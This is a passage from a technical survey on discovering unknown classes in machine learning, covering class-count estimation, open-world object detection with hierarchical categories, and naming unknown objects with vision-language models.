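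Such a subset could supply hard pseudo-labels for unknown classes, while the remaining samples keep soft ones. In the running example, a model with well-chosen class widths would select samples near the centres of U1, U2 and U3 and leave out those between clusters. It would avoid the stable error at U3 because it compares U3's samples with one another as well as with K2. But if the features had already merged two unknown classes, the model could assign both to one group with a probability close to 1.

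## How many unknown classes there are

Most methods described so far take the number of classes as input, but an unlabelled pool does not fully determine it. A rare class may have only two or three samples, which look like outliers of a larger class, and two classes may overlap in feature space. The number also depends on how broad a class should be, as with the car photographs.

### What a wrong number does

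Suppose a pool from the running example has 100 samples of each of the five classes. K-means chooses clusters that minimise the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres, and the labels keep K1 and K2 apart.

| Clusters | Sum of squared distances | Result | Accuracy on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 2,800 | K2 and U3 merge | 67 per cent |
| 5 | about 1,000 | Each class has its own cluster | 100 per cent |
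| 6 | about 940 | One class splits in half | 83 per cent if that class is unknown |

Merging two classes of 100 samples whose centres are $d$ apart adds $50d^2$ to the sum, so the smallest increase comes from merging U3 with its nearest neighbour, K2. The sum keeps falling as clusters are added and reaches zero when every sample has its own cluster, so the sum alone cannot determine the right number of clusters.

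Here a missing cluster lowers accuracy twice as much as a surplus one. It also turns a grouping error into a flagging error, because U3's samples are now assigned to K2. *ProtoGCD* describes the same effect in trained networks: with too few new outputs, they assign more samples of unknown classes to known ones. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* reports that a class count that is too low greatly reduces accuracy on unknown classes, while one that is too high does less harm. Its method therefore estimates the count every five epochs during a 30-epoch first stage and keeps the largest estimate.

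### The expected number in a Dirichlet process

The Dirichlet process mixture does not need a fixed number. After $i$ samples, the next one starts a new class with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i)$, before the model considers its features. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of classes among $n$ samples:

$$\mathbb{E}[K_n] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i}$$

The first sample always starts a new class, and with $\alpha = 1$ the second does so with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/3.

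| Samples | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 46.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 69.6 |

The expected number of classes keeps growing slowly, by about $2.3\alpha$ for every tenfold increase in samples. The model also gives a distribution over the number of classes, which for 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of 2.4 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 6.0 when $\alpha$ is 10.

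These expectations do not take the features into account. With 2,000 labelled samples of K1 and K2 and $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of new classes among the next 500 samples is only 0.22, although the pool above contains three. The features correct this by making a new class almost certain at the centre of U1. They can outweigh even the tiny $\alpha$ of *DP-BOA*, which forms many groups although its $\alpha$ alone implies practically one class however many samples arrive.

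However, if real classes are less regular than the model assumes, the model splits one class into several clusters, as Geng and Chen's method did with digits. The distribution over the number of classes then puts high probability on a wrong value.

### Choosing one number with a clustering score

The more common approach is to cluster the pool several times with different numbers and keep the number with the best score. The *silhouette score* compares two averages for each sample: $a$, its distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$, its distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its value is

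$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for a sample deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for one that lies closer to another cluster. In the running example, the average is about 0.7 with five clusters and about 0.6 with four or six, so the score finds the right number. It would also favour five if the user wanted a broader grouping, because it uses no information about what counts as a class.

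Other methods take that information from the known classes. According to He and colleagues, Vaze and colleagues run k-means with different numbers of clusters and choose the number that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled samples. *ProtoGCD* trains a network for three epochs with each candidate number and also checks whether the labelled and unlabelled samples of each known class have similar centres. If the network assigned all of U3 to the output for K2, that output's labelled samples would be centred at (3, 0) and its unlabelled ones at (6, 0), which would show that an output is missing.

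*Freeze and Cluster* (2025) learns a merging distance instead. It divides the known samples into three times as many clusters as there are known classes, then repeatedly merges the closest pair until there is one cluster per known class. It uses the smallest remaining distance between two clusters as the threshold. For new data, it again starts with many clusters and merges the closest pairs until all clusters are further apart than the threshold. In the running example, the threshold would be about 6, the distance between K1 and K2, and the method would find U1, U2 and U3 correctly. It would merge two unknown classes 5 units apart, even though their samples barely overlap.

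The table gives the range of estimates that He and colleagues collected from eight methods, one of them tested with two pretrained networks. The last column subtracts the known classes, assuming the usual split, in which 80 classes are known in CIFAR-100 and half are known in the other datasets.

| Dataset | True total | Estimated total | Unknown classes: true number | Unknown classes: implied estimate |
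|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 95–146 | 20 | 15–66 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 100–129 | 50 | 50–79 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 170–231 | 100 | 70–131 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 156–230 | 98 | 58–132 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 77–123 | 50 | 27–73 |

An error that looks moderate as a share of all classes is much larger as a share of the unknown ones. The estimate depends on the features as well as the method. Vaze and colleagues' procedure estimated 231 bird species with DINO features and 211 with DINOv2. A method that asks a person whether pairs of images show the same class came within two of the true number of classes on birds and cars, but it estimated 123 aircraft classes instead of 100.

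### ORCA with too many outputs

In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested how well ORCA works when it is given the wrong number of classes. An existing estimation method gave 124 classes for CIFAR-100, which has 100, so they trained ORCA with 124 outputs, of which it used 114. Accuracy on the unknown classes fell from 43.0 to 40.0 per cent, while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed (66.9 to 66.3). Accuracy on the unknown classes fell more for two older discovery methods, from 28.4 to 22.1 and from 22.9 to 15.4 per cent.

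The 14 surplus groups held 16 images each on average. Cao and colleagues found that these groups agreed with the true classes slightly better than the other groups did, and concluded that they were meaningful fragments of real classes. Together they contained about 220 images, less than 1 per cent of the 25,000 images of unknown classes, so they can directly account for at most about one of the three lost points. The regulariser may explain some of the rest, because it pushes the network to spread its predictions evenly over all 124 outputs.

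In a separate experiment, ORCA reached 41.7 per cent on the unknown classes when it started with 200 outputs and 39.6 per cent with 400. The result was better with 200 outputs than with 124, so part of the three-point drop may be variation between training runs. Both experiments test only overestimates, and ORCA cannot add outputs if the estimate is too low.

### VB-CGCD and errors that accumulate

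The number matters more when new classes arrive in stages, because the groups from one stage become the known classes of the next. Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, propose VB-CGCD for this setting. It represents every class as a Gaussian distribution over features, with its own mean and covariance. After fine-tuning a pretrained network on the labelled classes, they freeze it so that the stored distributions stay valid. Each later session then goes through these steps:

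1. K-means divides the new unlabelled samples into clusters, which supply provisional labels.
2. The method fits a Gaussian to each new cluster by *variational inference*, which approximates the distribution in a way that limits the influence of outliers.
3. It compares every sample with the old and new Gaussians by Mahalanobis distance and relabels it. Known samples that k-means put in a new cluster can return to their class here.
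4. It fits the new Gaussians again to the corrected labels and stores them.

Fitting stops once a new class is as spread out as the old classes are on average. A wider covariance shortens the Mahalanobis distances to a class, so some samples from neighbouring classes are assigned to it. In the running example, increasing U3's variance from 1 to 4 would move its boundary with K2 from (6, 0) to (5, 0).

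Dai and Chauhan started with half the classes labelled and added the rest over five sessions. They first gave the method the number of new classes in each session, then estimated that number with the silhouette score. The table shows percentage accuracy after the last session, on all classes and on those new in that session.

| Dataset | All classes, number given | All classes, number estimated | New classes, number given | New classes, number estimated |
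|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 56.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.5 | 74.8 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| CUB | 66.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 25.6 |

Estimating the number of new classes lowered overall accuracy by an average of 5.66 points, but accuracy rose slightly on TinyImageNet and fell by 12 points on CUB. Each new bird species in CUB had only 25 training images, against 400 to 1,000 per new class in the other datasets, which probably makes both the clusters and the silhouette score less reliable. On CIFAR-100, VB-CGCD still averaged 77.2 per cent over the five sessions, compared with 68.8 for Happy, an earlier method that also used the silhouette score.

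VB-CGCD has a probability distribution for each class but none for the number of classes. It chooses that number using the silhouette score, and later steps treat it as certain.

### Good–Turing and classes met once

Some questions require only the probability that the next sample belongs to a new class. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found an estimate of it that needs no model of the classes. If $M_1$ classes have appeared exactly once among $n$ samples, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

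$$P(\text{next sample is of a new class}) \approx \frac{M_1}{n}.$$

If 1,000 samples include 40 classes seen only once, the estimated probability that the next sample belongs to a new class is 4 per cent. This estimate assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the samples is equally likely. The last of $n+1$ samples belongs to a new class exactly when no other sample shares its class, and under exchangeability every sample is equally likely to be alone in its class. The probability that the last sample is new therefore equals the expected share of the $n+1$ samples that are alone in their class.

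For a Dirichlet process, the expected value of the Good–Turing estimate $M_1/n$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+n-1)$, almost the same as the process's probability of a new class. The Dirichlet process formula requires a value for $\alpha$, whereas Good–Turing requires knowing which samples share a class. A method must therefore group the flagged samples first, and grouping errors affect the estimate. With 300 flagged samples, the estimate is zero if the method forms three groups of 100, but 10 per cent if it leaves 30 outliers in groups of their own.

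The estimate also does not give the number of missing classes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) distinguishes the *missing mass* (the total probability of everything unseen) from the number of new classes that a larger sample would reveal. A missing mass of 5 per cent could come from one fairly common class or from a thousand very rare ones.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the labelled data are chosen by class. In HiCat's lung test, the researchers withheld 34 cell types, but the estimate would be zero because every type in the reference set had many cells. Labelling a random sample of the pool would avoid this, because those samples would be exchangeable with the rest.

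### Label sets that allow for a new class

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, whatever classifier it uses. It measures how poorly each labelled sample fits its own label, then drops any candidate label that fits the new sample worse than about 90 per cent of the labelled samples fit theirs. The guarantee assumes that the true label is among the candidates. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* proves that if the label is new with probability $q$, standard sets contain it with probability at most $1-q$. For a Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 100$ and 100 samples, $q$ is one half, so coverage is at most 50 per cent instead of the intended 90.

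The paper's remedy adds a "joker" to the set, which stands for every class absent from the data. The method removes the joker only when there is enough evidence that the class is not new. It measures that evidence with a *p-value*, where a small value means that a new class is unlikely:

$$\psi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{samples alone in their class that look at least as familiar as } x\}}{n+1}$$

A sample looks familiar if its features resemble those of classes that appear at least twice. Suppose there are 999 labelled samples and 49 of them are the only sample in their class. If four of the 49 look at least as familiar as the new sample, $\psi_0$ is 5/1,000 = 0.005. If all 49 do, it is 0.05, which is the Good–Turing estimate with a small correction. With a limit of 0.02, the method would remove the joker in the first case and keep it in the second.

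The method divides its permitted error of 10 per cent into three shares. The first covers the risk of leaving out a correct known label, and the second covers the risk of removing the joker when the class is new. The third allows the method to return the joker alone when the evidence for a new class is strong. The guarantee is proven for any fixed division of the error.

In a test on celebrity photographs, the researchers drew 2,000 people at random, used 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs, and aimed for 80 per cent coverage. Standard sets fell short at the smaller sizes because many people in the test photographs were not in the labelled data. The joker method stayed close to 80 per cent and used the joker less often as the labelled data grew. The version tested adjusts its error limits with an estimate of the missing mass and uses cross-validation to choose how to divide them, so the guarantee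 for fixed limits does not apply. It also includes the joker for some people in the labelled data, because it cannot always distinguish them from new people.

Like Good–Turing, the method assumes exchangeable data. Most category-discovery benchmarks deliberately remove classes, which breaks its guarantee. The joker is a single label for all unseen classes, so it does not help group them.

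## Giving an unknown sample a broader category or a name

Even when a method groups every unknown sample correctly, the groups have no meaningful labels. Group 24 may contain only zebras, but a self-driving car cannot use that number to predict that the thing ahead can walk into the road. A method can instead place the sample in a broader category or give it a name.

| Answer for a zebra | What the method needs | Does another unknown animal get the same answer? |
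|---|---|---|
| "Unknown class 24" | Other samples to compare it with | Not if the grouping is right |
| "Animal" | A taxonomy and some known animals | Yes |
| "Zebra" | A model that already links the word to images | Not if the name is right |

A taxonomy or a name also settles which of several valid groupings is wanted, such as by type or by colour.

Much of this work concerns *open-world object detection*, in which a detector draws a box around each object in an image and classifies it. Its training images have labelled boxes only for known classes, but it must also find objects of other classes and label them as unknown.

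### Numbered groups of unknown objects

Early open-world detectors gave all unknown objects one label. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *UC-OWOD*, divided them into several anonymous classes, in four steps:

1. The detector scores how object-like each region of the image is, whatever its class. Up to five high-scoring regions that match no known object receive the pseudo-label "unknown".
2. The classifier has one output per known class and several for unknown classes. The pseudo-label strengthens whichever unknown output already scores highest, so it carries no information about the right one.
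3. A second loss compares pairs of boxes by the cosine similarity of their outputs. It treats two unknown objects as the same class above an upper threshold, $0.95 - \lambda$, and as different classes below a lower one, $0.455 + 0.1\lambda$. It ignores pairs in between. As $\lambda$ grows, the thresholds meet at 0.5, so training moves from clear pairs to doubtful ones.
4. A clustering stage starts from k-means centres and sharpens the group memberships.

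Wu and colleagues tested the detector on 80 classes of everyday objects and gave it the correct number of classes. They matched its groups to classes with the Hungarian algorithm, then measured mean average precision, which is high when a detector ranks correct boxes above wrong ones. With 40 known classes, the detector scored 0.17 out of 100 on the unknown ones, compared with 15.5 for a detector trained on labels for all 80. Part of the gap comes from the test labels, which omit many real objects. For example, the detector put a house in a group of its own, but the test labels don't include houses, so such detections count as errors.

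### Unknown recall

*Unknown recall* is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown. A predicted box counts if the area it shares with the object's true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

Two later detectors, BOUND and NEST, raised unknown recall and also assign broader categories. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) introduced BOUND, and *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced NEST. The table gives unknown recall in per cent on M-OWODB, a standard benchmark that adds 20 known classes at a time. OrthogonalDet was the strongest earlier detector in the NEST paper's comparison.

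| Detector | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-OWOD | 2.4 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| BOUND | 20.9 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| NEST | 43.5 | 31.0 | 36.4 |

UC-OWOD's figures require the object to be in the right group as well, so its ordinary recall would be higher.

Unknown recall does not penalise false alarms, because a box around an unlabelled thing may contain a real object. A detector could therefore find almost everything by covering the image with boxes labelled "unknown". Most methods keep at most 100 boxes per image to prevent this. NEST uses more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects than its rivals do, but it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as they did when it was limited to the same number of unknown boxes.

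NEST's gain comes from a change in how the detector ranks its boxes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues traced 15,704 unknown objects through three versions of their detector:

- With outputs for known classes only, it gave a known label to every unknown object it located, which was 67.3 per cent of them. It labelled trucks as cars in 66 per cent of cases.
- With an added "not known" output, it labelled nearly all of these objects correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of the unknown objects survived the final selection of 100 boxes. Boxes on empty background had crowded them out, with a median "not known" probability of 0.84 against 0.69 for unknown objects.
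- With a separate score that predicts how well a box fits any object, it found 43.5 per cent.

An unknown object usually resembles some known class a little, as a zebra resembles a horse, but a patch of sky resembles none. Background therefore received the highest "not known" probabilities. Reversing the ranking raised recall from 0.5 to 37.6 per cent.

### Regions for broader categories

To assign a category, NEST needs a taxonomy, a tree with "object" at the root, categories such as "animal" below it and classes at the ends. It describes each known class by a Gaussian over a 32-number summary $z$ of the detector's features. A category $g$ is a mixture of the Gaussians of its $n_g$ members $j$, each widened by a learned amount $\Delta_g$:

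$$p_g(z) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{j} \mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_j,\ v_j + \Delta_g)$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are a member's mean and variance. When a category belongs to a larger one, a single wide Gaussian covering all its members represents it. NEST assigns an unknown object to the category with the highest density.

Suppose there is one feature, with dogs centred at 0 and giraffes at 4, each with variance 1. The root contains "animal" and "vehicle", and the vehicles are far away. An unknown zebra lies at 2.

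| Widening of "animal" | Density under "animal" | Density under "object" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.089 | Object |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.071 | Animal |

The zebra falls in a gap between two narrow peaks. The root covers this gap with one broad Gaussian, and widening the peaks fills it too.

NEST hides known classes during training to learn how wide each category should be, since it has no labelled examples of unknown classes such as the zebra. If it hides the giraffe, "animal" contains only the dog, and training pushes giraffe features towards "animal", so the "animal" region must widen. If it hides all animals, the correct label for a giraffe becomes "object", which stops other categories from spreading too far. NEST weights the two cases by how often each should occur among real unknown objects, as estimated from the known classes.

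Removing either part lowered accuracy. Without the hiding step, categories appear in training only as wrong answers for known objects, and the easiest way to keep them from being chosen is to spread them out until their density is low everywhere. Their variance grew to ten times that of the known classes they contained, compared with 3.6 times in the full method, and accuracy with 20 known classes fell from 65.0 to 48.5 per cent. Without widening, accuracy with 60 known classes fell from 49.5 to 37.5 per cent.

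Like the per-class scores, this method describes an unknown sample only by its relation to known classes. With K1 and K2 as the only known classes, it would therefore give the centres of U1 and U2 the same category.

### Known classes decide which categories are available

NEST removes any category whose known members all fall in one branch, because nothing distinguishes the category from that branch. If the cup is the only known kitchen object, there is no "kitchen" category, and the most specific correct answer for a fork is "object".

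This rule exposes a problem with the two standard benchmarks, which tend to introduce all classes of a category together. "Object" was the only valid answer for 90 to 97 per cent of unknown test objects on M-OWODB, depending on the stage, and for all of them on S-OWODB. A method that always answered "object" would therefore get a nearly perfect score. To address this, Zhang, Gao and colleagues built R-OWODB, which introduces the same 80 classes in random order.

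They compared NEST with four methods from image classification. HND also learns by hiding known classes, and HSC moves down the taxonomy as long as its confidence stays above a threshold. DARTS favours the most informative answer that meets a target accuracy, and ProHOC, an earlier method by Wallin and colleagues, minimises the expected distance to the right answer in the taxonomy. All five received the same boxes from NEST's detector. The table gives the percentage of detected unknown objects that received the correct category.

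| | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects for which "object" is correct | 54.2 | 17.1 | 0 |
| HND | 56.4 | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| ProHOC | 58.9 | 27.3 | 17.8 |
| HSC | 64.6 | 34.6 | 45.4 |
| DARTS | 62.1 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| NEST | 65.0 | 36.9 | 49.5 |

With 20 known classes, always answering "object" would probably score about 54 per cent, so even the best result improves on that only modestly. NEST's lead is clear only with 60 known classes, where the answer must be one of nine categories. At that stage, NEST found and correctly categorised 26.7 per cent of all unknown objects, with missed objects included in the total.

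BOUND's classifier has outputs for both classes and categories, and it multiplies each class's score by its parent category's score raised to a learned power. With a class score of 0.9 and a parent score of 0.5, the result is 0.45 if the power is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. For boxes that match no labelled object, training lowers the scores of specific classes but not those of categories. An unfamiliar animal can therefore score high for "animal" but low for "dog" and "cat", and BOUND labels it an unknown animal.

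BOUND assigned the right parent category to 15 to 30 per cent of the unknown objects it found on M-OWODB, but to only 4 to 5 per cent on S-OWODB. Zhang, Lu and Betz give the same explanation as the NEST study, that a detector trained only on animals cannot learn the category "food". Their measure requires the object's true parent, even if no member of that category was in the training data, whereas NEST's requires the most specific category available. Under NEST's rule, "object" would have been correct every time on S-OWODB, so the same detector could get a low score under one rule and a perfect score under the other.

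When Zhang, Lu and Betz split the roughly 1,200 classes of the LVIS dataset at random, BOUND's accuracy was 79.5 per cent with a three-level taxonomy and 38.1 per cent with a five-level one. Accuracy is also measured only on the objects a detector finds. On M-OWODB with 20 known classes, removing the link between child and parent scores raised accuracy from 29.9 to 31.5 per cent but lowered unknown recall from 20.9 to 19.6 per cent.

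Wallin and colleagues examined the plant and animal photographs that ProHOC had placed in a broader category. In 59 per cent of cases the category was either correct or contained the correct one, and in 40 per cent it was exactly one level too general. A category that is too general in this way still applies to the plant or animal, but measures that accept only an exact match count it as an error.

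### Choosing a name from a list

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions to map both into the same vector space, so a photograph of a zebra lies near the phrase "a photo of a zebra". A user can then classify images with a list of class names and no labelled images. Correct names also group the samples, since samples with the same name belong to the same group, and the groups do not have to be matched to classes afterwards.

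*SECOS* applies this to open-world semi-supervised learning. It receives labelled images of the known classes and a list of names for all classes, including the unknown ones. A language model writes descriptions of every class, and a CLIP model compares each unlabelled image with them. The closest matches become pseudo-labels.

Within each training batch, the method also lists the plausible classes for each image, up to a total probability that depends on the batch, and the images that score unusually high for each class. An image receives a pseudo-label only if it and exactly one class are on each other's lists. Also pseudo-labelling images that matched several classes lowered accuracy on the unknown species of CUB from 75.1 to 70.7 per cent.

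The table shows accuracy on the unknown classes for three methods that use CLIP. The evaluators matched the outputs of SimGCD and TextGCD to classes, while *SECOS* had to give the correct name.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 79.5 | 81.9 | 54.6 | 73.1 |
| TextGCD | 71.6 | 85.2 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| *SECOS* | 82.6 | 89.8 | 75.1 | 94.4 |

The best competitors were ahead by about three points on photographs of flowers and one point on photographs of pets. *SECOS* was scored more strictly than SimGCD, but it had the names of the unknown classes, which SimGCD lacked. Those names also make the learning possible. When trained only on the labelled images, the same network reached 14.4 per cent on the unknown classes of CIFAR-100 and 22.6 per cent on those of CUB.

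*SECOS* assumes that every image belongs to a class on the list. If an object's class is missing from the list, the original problem returns, and an unknown class receives a known label. *The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in detectors that take a list of names as input. Given only eight names at a time from a set of 80, Grounding DINO-L reported about 52% of the objects whose names were missing as one of the eight. In one photograph it reported a vase as a bowl.

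Adding names that CLIP proposed for the image as context reduced the number from 52 to 10, even though the detector could still report only the eight original classes. Names of objects in the image helped far more than the same number of names of absent objects. But a closely related name could lower the score of a real member of a requested class.

### Naming without a list

Multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can name an object without a list of possible classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested how much worse they classify images without one, using 31,250 ImageNet images with corrected labels. In one setting, they gave the model all 1,000 class names. In the other, they let it answer freely and converted its answer to the nearest class name in a text-embedding space.

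| Model | Free answer | Answer from the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2 | 72.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6 | 52.8 |

Two of the four models did better without the list. One reason is that models given the list sometimes answered with a name that was not on it, which counted as an error. Converting those answers to the nearest listed name raised LLaVA-OneVision from 52.8 to 62.8 per cent. This conversion suits a test where the class is always on the list, but it would replace a correct name for a new object with a wrong one.

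Free-form answers are often correct but too general, such as "flower" for a daisy. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers more specific without making more of them wrong. A second language model grades each answer against the true label as wrong, an abstention, generic ("dog" for a Samoyed), less specific ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), specific, or more specific than the label.

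They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. The model answers ten times for each image, and an answer earns the reward only if its grade matches the best of the ten. If the best answer for the golden-winged warbler is "warbler", then "warbler" earns the reward and "bird" does not, but "bird" earns it if the model never does better. Training therefore does not push the model to guess a species that it never gets right.

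Training used 3,000 bird photographs, and the tests used other subjects. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average grade of those answers, which is 0.5 if all are generic and 1 if all are specific.

| Version of the model | Flowers, food and pets: correctness | Specificity | Cars and aircraft: correctness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.919 | 0.555 |
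| Told to "be specific" | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| Reward only for specific answers | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Reward adapted to each image | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.818 |
| Best of 64 original answers | 0.984 | 0.889 | 0.998 | 0.770 |

On flowers, food and pets, the adapted reward made answers more specific without reducing correctness. On cars and aircraft, the share of wrong answers rose from 8.1 to 14.5 per cent. The last row is an upper estimate, since picking the best of 64 answers requires the true label. It shows that the original model could often produce the right name but rarely did so on a single attempt.

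Much of the benefit comes from giving any reward to general answers. A fixed scale that gives half the reward for a generic answer and three quarters for a less specific one reached correctness of 0.874 and specificity of 0.884 on flowers, food and pets. Its answers were less specific than those from the adapted reward but more often right. The method does not estimate uncertainty when the model is in use. It uses the spread of the ten answers only during training, and the trained model almost never abstained, so a user cannot tell from a confident name whether the other attempts would have agreed.

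### What is unknown to a pretrained model

A class can be unknown because it has no labelled images, because its name is missing from the list, or because nothing in the model's pretraining connects its appearance to a name. Most benchmarks test only the first case because pretraining has often covered their "unknown" classes, as with the bird species in CUB.

This overlap may matter less for grouping than for naming. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compared networks pretrained with and without images of the unseen classes, and found only a marginal difference in accuracy on a dataset of office objects. The network pretrained without those images had also seen less data overall, which may explain even this small difference.

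Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, defined the unknown separately for each model, so the same concept can be known to one model and unknown to another. A model $m$ recognises a concept in an image if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold $\tau_m$. They set $\tau_m$ using 2,000 ordinary images, so that only about 5 per cent of such images would exceed it for any of 553 concept names.

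Their benchmark has 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, concepts affected by the passage of time and concepts from cultures that models tend to cover poorly. They tested 37 vision-language models released from 2021 to 2025. The best model recognised 79.8 per cent of the image–concept pairs in the full set and 59.6 per cent in a harder subset. Average recognition on the harder subset rose from 22.8 per cent for the 2021 models to 48.4 per cent for the 2022 models, but only to 52.4 per cent for the 2025 models.

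These figures probably overstate how much is unknown. The harder subset consists of images that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned concept, so it may include web images that do not show the concept. A model can also rank the right name above all others and still fall below the threshold. The test also requires a candidate name, so it cannot flag a sample whose name nobody has supplied.

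New cell types are the clearest case of this last kind. If biologists have not yet described a type, it has no name for a model to learn or choose from a list of candidates. A method can still put the type's cells in one group, and may be able to place that group in a broader category if the reference set contains related types. A biologist can name the group later, after studying it. HiCat's lung test could only imitate this situation, because biologists had already named all 34 types that the test treated as unknown.
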